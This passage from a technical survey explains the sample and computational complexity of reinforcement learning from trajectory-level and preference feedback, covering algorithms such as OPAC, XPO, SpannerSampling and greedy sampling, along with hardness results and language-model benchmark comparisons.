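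Zhan and colleagues prove that the weaker requirement of a bounded per-step ratio is not enough in general, even for additive rewards and unlimited data. For example, suppose a packing robot takes two steps, and half the recorded trajectories come from a robot that always chose + and half from one that always chose −. Both actions appear half the time at each step, so the per-step ratio for the policy (+,−) is 2. But the answers depend only on θ₁ + θ₂, so we cannot tell from them, however many we collect, whether (+,−) is better than (−,+).

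*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that per-step coverage is enough if all the data come from one Markov policy, whose actions depend only on the current step and state. The pooled data from the two robots do not meet this condition because the second action always repeats the first. Under a Markov policy, what happens after a given state is independent of what happened before it. If the learner's reward had errors that varied before the state, later errors could not reliably cancel them, so the total error would also vary and would be detectable in the data. Jia and colleagues prove that moving from the data to another policy multiplies the mean squared error of the total reward by at most about H³ times the per-step ratio.

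This justifies a simple method that fits an additive reward by maximum likelihood, uses it to fill in the missing per-step rewards, and runs any offline algorithm for numerical rewards. In tabular environments, every part can run in polynomial time, even with unknown transitions. But the learner uses a single estimated reward, so the data must cover every policy it might return. The error bound also contains a factor of exp(2R), where R is the range of total rewards. When the state includes the whole history, as in text generation, per-step coverage is no easier to achieve than trajectory coverage.

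### A pessimistic actor–critic

OPAC, the algorithm in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, needs per-step coverage of only the best policy. The data must again come from one Markov policy. OPAC is an actor–critic method, which alternates between estimating the current policy's Q-values (the critic) and improving the policy (the actor). Each round has two stages.

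1. Choose a critic and a reward function together. They should fit the evaluator's answers and be consistent with each other across the recorded transitions. Subject to this, the critic should rate the current policy's actions as low as possible relative to the recorded ones.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by an exponential function of its Q-value under this critic, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.

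At the end, OPAC returns a random choice among the policies from all rounds. It never builds a transition model.

In the basic version, each trajectory has a noisy numerical label whose average is the total reward. If the function classes can represent the rewards and Q-values, about H⁴C/ε² trajectories suffice, where C is now the per-step ratio for the best policy. A matching lower bound shows that, in the worst case, H⁴/ε² trajectories are necessary even when C is at most 2. When the learner sees a reward at every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε².

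The hard case is much like the packing robot, with deterministic transitions, one state per step and two actions. If every label is either 0 or H, n labels determine the effect of one step to within about H/√n. The losses from H such errors add up to about H²/√n, which falls to ε when n is about H⁴/ε².

For comparisons, OPAC replaces the squared error in the labels with the logistic loss. The main term of the bound is still H²√(C/n), multiplied by a constant that depends on the comparison model. This constant plays a similar role to κ, so it can grow exponentially with H if the evaluator's noise stays fixed. The H⁴ lower bound applies to numerical labels.

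The theorems assume that OPAC runs for at least n rounds and solves the first stage exactly in each one. For general function classes, the first stage is a joint search over critics and rewards, with no efficient method. In a tabular MDP, it is a convex problem. The term that favors a low critic is linear in the Q-values, and the logistic loss is convex in the rewards. The consistency term is also convex, because it sums the squared differences between each Q-value and the average of its recorded targets, which are linear in the rewards and the next step's Q-values. OPAC can therefore learn from comparisons in polynomial time in tabular environments with unknown transitions, for a given comparison model.

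### Rewards that do not add up

The same paper studies objectives that combine per-step rewards in other ways. In the all-success objective, each step succeeds or fails, and a trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the packing robot must find a hidden sequence of H choices, and the choices in the recorded data were made by coin toss. Almost every recorded trajectory is then worth 0, and the learner needs on the order of 2^H trajectories. For H = 20, any learner with at most 262,144 trajectories has an average shortfall of at least 1/8 in the worst case.

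The barrier also applies to comparisons, because a learner that sees the labels could use them to generate Bradley–Terry answers itself. Unlimited computing power would not help here, whereas the learner in the 3-SAT example had enough information but not enough computing time.

Generalised OPAC handles some objectives that can be computed backwards, one step at a time, if the value at each step is a linear function of the value of the remaining steps. Its bound for numerical labels is polynomial in H and two coefficients. One measures how well total outcomes distinguish different per-step rewards, and the other measures how well the backward recursion preserves the differences. Both coefficients can be exponential for the all-success objective.

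When an episode ends at the first negative reward, the total reward also doesn't always show whether the run failed. A run with rewards 1, 1 and −1 has the same total as one with ten rewards of 0.1, but the first ended in failure. The theorem doesn't cover this objective because a tiny change in one reward can determine whether the episode continues.

### Does this only move the exploration problem?

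One objection is that someone still has to choose the recorded trajectories. Covering every policy with as few comparisons as possible requires finding pairs with a large bonus, which Zhu and colleagues recommend for learners that can collect new data. If this search is NP-hard for an online learner, it is also NP-hard for whoever designs the dataset.

A good dataset may not require the search, although the objection is correct about optimal datasets. Suppose the packing robot's data consist of N pairs of trajectories, each chosen by independent coin tosses. On average, each comparison adds 2 to every diagonal entry of V and nothing elsewhere, whereas the optimal design adds 4. Random data therefore need only about twice as many comparisons as the optimal design, even though finding the best pair exactly in this environment can be as hard as Max-Cut.

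Existing data may also be good enough, since pessimism requires coverage of only one good policy. Records from a competent human operator could provide that coverage even if they contain nothing about most alternatives. The learner cannot check the coverage in advance because the best policy is unknown, but its guarantee against the reference still holds if coverage is poor.

Randomly collected data are inadequate when interesting states are hard to reach. If a robot must make 20 correct binary choices in a row to reach a room, choosing at random gets it there about once in a million episodes. In tabular environments, reward-free exploration solves this problem in polynomial time by learning how to reach each state. With enough comparisons of trajectories collected this way, the data cover every policy well, and the learner can act on its best estimate without pessimism.

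## Exploration when the policy is a language model

A language model can face the same difficulty as a robot that must make 20 correct choices in a row. It writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a good response may need a long series of tokens that the model seldom produces together. But training starts from a base model that already writes fluently, so the learner doesn't have to start by choosing tokens at random. How often the base model produces good responses affects the computation time for exploration, even if the learner needs little feedback.

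### Responses as actions

The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and each action appends a token, so the transitions are deterministic and known. Value iteration is still impractical because every partial response is a separate state. Theorists often treat the whole response y as a single action instead. This gives a one-step problem, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible actions for responses of 100 tokens.

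Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the base model π_ref. For a given prompt, the learner maximises

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is a response from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over these responses, and it is zero only if the two models are identical. Here β is the weight of the penalty, not the radius of an ellipsoid. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the best values for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02.

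The model that maximises J has an exact formula:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y') exp(r(y')/β)

and the sum runs over all responses y'. To see why, we can substitute the formula into the objective, which gives

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π*. Any other model falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from π*.

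Suppose good responses have reward 1, all others have reward 0, and the base model gives a good response once in a million tries. The table shows the formula's results for this case.

| β | Weight of a good response, exp(1/β) | Chance that π* gives a good response | Largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 21,600 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 99.8% | 998,000 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | almost 100% | 1,000,000 |

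With β = 0.1, the penalty is so strong that even the best model rarely gives a good response. The two smaller values let the model change its behaviour completely, and exploration matters in those cases.

### Why the formula is not enough

If we know the reward, we can immediately compute the numerator of π*(y) for any response. Sampling a response from π* is much harder. To sample token by token, we need the probability of each next token under π*. This is proportional to the base model's probability for that token times the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's possible continuations. A small sample of continuations will usually miss a good response that occurs once in a million tries.

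Rejection sampling avoids computing the sum. The learner draws a response from the base model and keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − 1)/β), so it always keeps a good response and almost never keeps a bad one. The responses it keeps follow π* exactly. The average number of draws per kept response is the ratio in the last column of the table, which is about a million for β = 0.05. A million draws from the base model contain at least one good response only 63% of the time.

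No method can sample quickly from π* for every reward unless NP = RP. Suppose the parcel customer's conditions encode a 3-SAT formula, the base model chooses between two options with equal probability at each of H steps, and β = 1/H. A response that satisfies the formula then has e^H times the weight of any response that doesn't. There are only 2^H responses, so if the formula is satisfiable, a single sample from π* satisfies it with probability at least 1/(1 + (2/e)^H), which is 99.8% for H = 20. A fast sampler would therefore solve 3-SAT. This argument is derived here for the example and isn't a published theorem.

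### Adding optimism to a direct preference loss

The formula for π* has another use. We can solve it for the reward, and Z cancels when we compare two responses:

r(y) − r(y') = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log(π*(y')/π_ref(y')).

In 2023 Rafailov and others used this to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), substitutes the right side into the Bradley–Terry likelihood and adjusts π directly. An online version repeatedly samples two responses from the current model, obtains a preference between them, and updates the model.

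Online DPO explores only by chance. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can fail even with two possible responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a base model for which, with constant probability, every model trained in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds has a shortfall of at least 1/8. For β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. The failure occurs because the base model gives the better response so rarely that it never comes up for comparison in those rounds.

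Their own algorithm, Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), draws one response y from the current model and another, ỹ, from the base model. After each comparison, it chooses the model π that minimises

α Σ log π(ỹ_i) − Σ log σ(β log[π(y_i⁺)/π_ref(y_i⁺)] − β log[π(y_i⁻)/π_ref(y_i⁻)]),

where y_i⁺ is the preferred response in comparison i and y_i⁻ is the other one. The second sum is the DPO loss. The first is new, and in code it takes one extra line.

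The new term makes the learner optimistic. Suppose π is the best model for some reward function r. By the formula above,

β log π(ỹ) = β log π_ref(ỹ) + r(ỹ) − β log Z.

The learner cannot change β log π_ref(ỹ), so making log π(ỹ) small means making β log Z − r(ỹ) large. Since β log Z is the highest value of J under r, this difference is the amount by which the best model's J exceeds the reward of the base model's response. XPO therefore favours reward functions under which a large improvement over the base model is possible, as long as they fit the answers reasonably well.

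For example, suppose the only responses are a common one and a rare one. If both samples are the common response, the comparison gives no information and the DPO loss is the same for every model. The optimism term is smallest for the model that gives the rare response as often as the model class allows, so the learner will probably try it next. If the rare response is bad, the evaluator's answers raise the DPO loss of that model and the learner returns to the common response.

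**What XPO assumes.** The transitions must be deterministic, because the identity between rewards and log-probabilities holds for each trajectory only in that case. The theorem also needs three properties of the model class:

- It contains π*.
- |log(π(y)/π_ref(y))| is at most V_max/β for every model and response.
- Its coverability, written C_Π, is small. This is the smallest number for which some single distribution gives every response at least 1/C_Π of the probability that any model in the class gives it.

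Coverability does not depend on the base model. Suppose a class contains one model that always gives the common response and one that always gives the rare response. An equal mixture of the two gives each response with probability 1/2, so C_Π is at most 2, no matter how rarely the base model gives the rare response.

**What it guarantees.** If rewards lie between 0 and R and the class contains N models, XPO finds an ε-optimal model after about

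(V_max + R)² · e^(4R) · C_Π · log N / ε²

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. The exponential dependence on the reward range remains, but exp(1/β) is gone. These guarantees are for the worst case and can be very loose. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, log N alone is about 90 billion.

**What it leaves to gradient descent.** The theorem assumes that the learner minimises the XPO objective exactly. In the simplest case, the models have the form

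π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(⟨θ, φ(y)⟩/β).

Xie and colleagues call these log-linear policies. The DPO loss is then convex in θ, but log π_θ(ỹ) is a linear function minus the convex function log Z, so adding it makes the objective nonconvex. As in the search for the most informative pair, the learner is trying to make a convex function large, in this case log Z. They note that the problem becomes convex if β is at least roughly the size of the reward range, and they expect it to get harder as β goes to zero. Gradient descent can run on the objective, but it may stop at a poor local minimum.

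### Which responses to compare

XPO draws its second response from the base model. Xie and colleagues report that drawing both responses from the current model can prevent exploration, even if the base model already covers good responses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proves a similar result for VPO, a related algorithm by Cen and others. In its example, the base model chooses equally often among three responses with rewards 1, 0 and 0. VPO is optimistic about how far its policy can beat a fixed calibration policy, which in the simplest case always gives the good response. The learner is uncertain how much better than the good response the two bad ones might be, so it keeps sampling them. But it compares them with each other, which doesn't resolve the uncertainty. With probability at least 16%, the shortfall stays at ½ or more for about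 ½·exp(R/β) rounds after the first, or about 11,000 rounds for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

Comparisons with the base model can also reveal little about which of two good responses is better. In the paper's second example, two responses have rewards of 10 and 8, but the base model gives a response with reward 0 in all but two of 10,000 tries, so both good responses beat it nearly every time. In this example, with probability at least 1/64, an XPO-style learner can have a shortfall of at least 0.01 in every round from the second to the ten-thousandth. This doesn't contradict XPO's guarantee, which contains a factor exponential in the reward range.

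To fix this, the paper compares a response from the current model with one from the previous round's model, using the same comparator as Wu and Sun. The comparator then improves along with the learner. The resulting regret bound has no exponential factor, but it contains the square of the number of possible responses, which for a language model is itself exponential in response length.

### How much sampling is necessary

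XPO's guarantee covers the number of comparisons but not the computation needed to find the next model. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) account for both in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* In their framework, the learner can access the language model only through a sampling oracle, which returns a response and its feature vector. They consider two versions of the oracle, both using log-linear models.

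- The weak oracle samples from the base model.
- The strong oracle samples from π_θ for any θ the learner chooses.

The number of oracle calls is a lower bound on running time. The feedback in the theorems is a numerical reward for each response, not a comparison between responses.

The key quantity is the coverage coefficient C (the last column of the table above), which is the largest ratio π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y. A large C means that the base model π_ref is much less likely than the best model π* to produce some response. If rewards are between 0 and R, C is at most exp(R/β).

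To prove the lower bound, Foster and colleagues construct a problem with one hidden good response. Its feature vector is the unknown θ*, which has length 1, and every other response has the zero vector. The learner needs very little feedback because it can recognise the good response from its features once the model generates it, but getting the model to generate it is difficult.

The learner can keep sampling from the base model, which takes about C tries. With the strong oracle it can also guess a direction θ and sample from π_θ. This multiplies the odds of the good response by exp(⟨θ, θ*⟩/β), so a guess with an inner product of only β helps by a factor of e at most. In high dimensions, nearly all guesses have an even smaller inner product with θ*. Foster and colleagues prove that every learner in the framework needs a number of oracle calls of at least order

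min{ exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C },

unless it requests rewards for at least an eighth of all possible responses. For β = 0.02 and at least 125,000 features, the first two terms are at least 7 × 10¹⁰. If the base model gives the good response once in a million tries, the minimum is then C, or about a million calls.

Unlike the NP-hardness results, this bound does not depend on unproved assumptions. But it applies only to learners that treat the model as a source of samples, so it does not cover a learner that could work out the good response from the model's parameters.

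### SpannerSampling

Foster and colleagues also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs only the weak oracle. Its running time is polynomial in C, but the amount of feedback it needs does not depend on C. A spanner here is a small set of response pairs whose feature differences cover the directions that matter.

To build the spanner, the learner draws many pairs of responses to each prompt from the base model and computes each pair's bonus, ‖φ(y) − φ(y')‖ in the norm of V⁻¹. If a pair's bonus exceeds a threshold ν, the learner requests rewards for both responses, updates V and moves on to the next prompt. Pairs below the threshold use computing time but no feedback. By the elliptical potential argument, the learner requests rewards for at most about 2d/ν² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, however many it draws.

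The learner samples pairs of responses from the base model, which avoids the hard problem of finding the pair with the largest bonus among all responses. It may miss directions that appear only in responses the base model almost never produces. But π* gives any response at most C times the base model's probability, so if the learner draws many more than C pairs per prompt, π* also rarely produces responses in the missed directions.

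**Exploring.** In each later round, the learner does the following.

1. Estimate θ by least squares from all the rewards so far.
2. Draw a response y' from the base model.
3. Draw a second response y by rejection sampling, with base-model probabilities weighted by exp(⟨θ, φ(y) − φ(y')⟩/β). If the bonus of the pair is above ν, treat the estimated difference in reward as zero.
4. Request rewards for both responses.

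The rule in step 3 limits how many draws rejection sampling needs. The threshold ν is β divided by the radius of the confidence ellipsoid, so for every pair below it, the estimated difference in reward is wrong by at most β. The weight exp(difference/β) is then wrong by a factor of at most e. Without the rule, a bad estimate could give a very large weight to an extremely rare response, and rejection sampling would need far more than C draws to find it.

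At the end, the learner picks the model from a random round. With rewards between 0 and R, the expected shortfall is at most ε after about

(R²/β) · d² / min(ε, β)

requests for rewards. The number of samples from the base model is about C·R²/β² times the square of this. With d = 10, R = 1, β = ε = 0.05 and C equal to a million, the formulas give 40,000 rewards and 6 × 10¹⁷ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second number is polynomial but far out of reach. Foster and colleagues leave open whether the polynomial can be improved. The finished model is also expensive to use, because each response still takes on the order of C samples from the base model.

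SpannerSampling learns from comparisons by fitting θ with logistic regression instead of least squares. Foster and colleagues state in an appendix that the guarantee stays the same, except that the number of comparisons gains a factor of exp(R).

### Why a better training loss does not help

SpannerSampling uses its extra computation to draw and discard samples, whereas XPO changes the loss and then samples directly from the trained model. Foster and colleagues call a learner proper if every response it submits for feedback is a direct sample from some π_θ. Assuming the randomised exponential time hypothesis, they prove that no proper learner can always have both low data requirements and polynomial running time, even if the running time may be polynomial in exp(1/β).

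The construction encodes Max-k-DNF, a logical problem in which the goal is to find a truth assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, where each clause requires k variables to have specific values. Each clause becomes a response, and each θ corresponds to an assignment. The construction adds an uninformative null response, which π_θ gives nearly every time unless θ satisfies a large share of the clauses. A proper learner must therefore nearly solve the logical problem before it receives any useful feedback. SpannerSampling can instead draw from the base model until a clause appears and request feedback only then.

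This settles a question Xie and colleagues raised. XPO needs few samples, but no polynomial-time method can implement it for all log-linear models under the same hypothesis. The result concerns the worst case, so gradient descent may still do well on the problems developers face.

### Exploring token by token

A response can be rare even if each of its tokens is common, just as a long trajectory can be rare in a fixed dataset. A learner that could tell after each token whether its partial response could still lead to a good one would need only a few tries per token.

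Foster and colleagues give a second algorithm, MTSS, that explores this way. It works backwards from the last token, as value iteration does, and collects informative partial responses to continue from. Its running time is polynomial in the largest ratio of π*'s next-token probabilities to the base model's. For a response of 20 tokens, each with probability ½ under the base model, this ratio is at most 2, while C can be about a million.

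This requires the stronger assumption that the next-token probabilities of π* themselves have the log-linear form, with known features of the text so far. A reward that is a sum of linear per-token terms doesn't guarantee this, because the next-token probabilities also depend on everything that might follow. The 3-SAT example shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. Its base model chooses every token with probability ½, so the token-level ratio is at most 2, yet sampling from π* is hard. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-size set of easily computed features can make the assumption true for every formula.

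### Greedy sampling

The penalty can also make deliberate exploration unnecessary, at least if β is not small. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies an algorithm without bonuses, confidence sets or random noise. In each round, the algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood, computes the optimal policy for that estimate under the penalty, and compares a response from this policy with one from the base model.

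If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any reward function, the policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its probability under the base model. Samples from the base model therefore provide some information about every response the learner might need to produce.

The regret grows only as

exp(1/β) · d_E · log(N·T),

where d_E is the eluder dimension and N is the number of reward functions in the class. It is logarithmic in T because small errors cost very little under the penalised objective. The shortfall is β times a KL divergence, and for a small error e in the rewards this is about e²/(2β). If errors shrink as 1/√t, the loss in round t shrinks as 1/t, and these losses add up to about log T. The √T lower bounds don't apply, because they concern regret without a penalty. Also, the regret here counts only the learned model and not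 the base model's responses.

Wu and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for general preferences that no reward function explains, where an equilibrium policy replaces the optimal one. They present the factor exp(1/β) as a trade-off for avoiding a computationally demanding optimisation. This factor is 2.7 for β = 1 but about 5 × 10²¹ for β = 0.02, so the result is consistent with the failure of Online DPO for small β. In their simulations, with β = 1, six actions and five-dimensional features, greedy sampling had slightly higher regret than optimistic methods. They did not test a language model, and their bound excludes the computation needed to sample from the penalised optimum.

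### Learning from outcomes alone

A language model often receives a single judgment on a complete response, such as whether a proof is correct. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of feedback in general environments, where the learner sees one number for each trajectory.

Their main algorithm searches jointly for a Q-function and a per-step reward function that predict a high value for the starting state, satisfy the Bellman equation, and match the observed total rewards. It needs about C_Π·d·H³/ε² episodes, where d measures the size of the function classes and C_Π is now the coverability of single state-action pairs. Fitting the reward first and adding optimism afterwards can fail even with unlimited data, because the learner may get stuck collecting trajectories that no longer reveal its mistakes.

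The search is a max–min problem, and Chen and colleagues describe such problems as computationally inefficient. Deterministic transitions remove the inner minimisation. The reward of a step is then exactly the Q-value of the chosen action minus the best Q-value in the next state, so every candidate Q-function f predicts a total reward for the trajectory:

Σ [ f(s_h, a_h) − max f(s_{h+1}, a') ],

where the maximum runs over actions a'. The simpler algorithm chooses the f with the highest starting value after subtracting the squared errors of these predictions. It needs no separate reward function and about H⁴/ε² episodes, times similar measures of coverability and class size. For a language model, the maximum runs over the vocabulary, so evaluating the loss for one response is easy. Finding the best f is still a nonconvex problem in general, and the paper claims only that this version is easier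 to implement efficiently.

The preference version extends the main algorithm, so it keeps the max–min problem. It replaces the squared error in total reward with the logistic loss and compares each new trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Optimism then applies to how much more reward a policy earns than the reference policy. The number of comparisons needed is of the same order as the number of episodes the main algorithm needs, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the evaluator's noise.

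**Learning from total rewards.** Chen and colleagues also construct two-step environments in which about d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner sees the reward of each step, but exponentially many in d are needed if it sees only the total. A simple example shows how this can happen. Let the action be a vector a of length 1, and let z = ⟨θ, a⟩ − ½ for an unknown θ of length 1. Suppose the first step gives reward z and the second gives max(0, −z). Each first-step reward is a linear measurement of θ, so without noise 200 well-chosen actions determine θ in 200 dimensions. But the total reward is max(0, z), which is zero unless ⟨θ, a⟩ > ½. A random direction meets this condition with probability at most e⁻²⁵, or about one in 70 billion.

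This gap is statistical, like the one for the all-success objective, so unlimited computing power would not help. If the total reward is linear in known features, this particular difficulty disappears, because every trajectory provides a measurement of θ.

### Tests on language models

Xie and colleagues tested XPO on a version of the open model Llama-3-8B that others had already fine-tuned on instructions. They ran three rounds, each with a large batch of comparisons, and another trained model supplied the preferences instead of people. The baseline was the same procedure without the optimism term. They also evaluated a model by Dong and others, whose training compared the best and worst of eight responses and so needed four times as many responses per comparison.

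| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on preferences | 9.1 | 9.4 | 73.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 | 72.9 | 63.6 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
| Best and worst of eight | 31.7 | 23.1 | 78.6 | 63.4 |

The first two columns are win rates on chat benchmarks. XPO ended about two points ahead of DPO on both, although it was slightly behind after the first round. Xie and colleagues caution that results on these benchmarks can vary by three to four points between training runs with different random seeds, so XPO's lead could be due to chance. The experiment shows that XPO fits into an ordinary training pipeline without obvious harm to other abilities. The theory predicts the largest advantage for XPO in finding responses that the base model almost never gives, but the experiment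 does not test this.

Zhang and colleagues bring the design matrix into language-model training with their algorithm, DEPO. They represent a response by averaging the hidden states of the model's last layer over its tokens, and then compress the result with a fixed random projection. A comparison's feature difference then gives a bonus in the norm of V⁻¹. They replace the theoretical radius with a scale that keeps the typical bonus constant, and add the following term to the DPO objective for each recorded response y':

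α · σ(β log(π(y')/π_ref(y')) + bonus).

The learner maximises this term, so it always pushes the probability of y' upwards, and the bonus changes the strength of that push. If the model has made y' much less likely, so that the first part is −3, a bonus of 2 strengthens the push by moving the sum to −1, where the logistic curve is more than four times as steep. If the first part is already +1, the same bonus weakens the push. The term therefore mainly discourages the learner from abandoning a response too early because of a few unfavourable answers.

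Zhang and colleagues report consistent improvements over several strong baselines. Their practical objective takes little compute to evaluate because it computes the bonus only for responses that some earlier model has produced. The bonus can keep a rare response in use after it appears, but the learner still has to sample a good response first, even if it comes up only once in a million tries.
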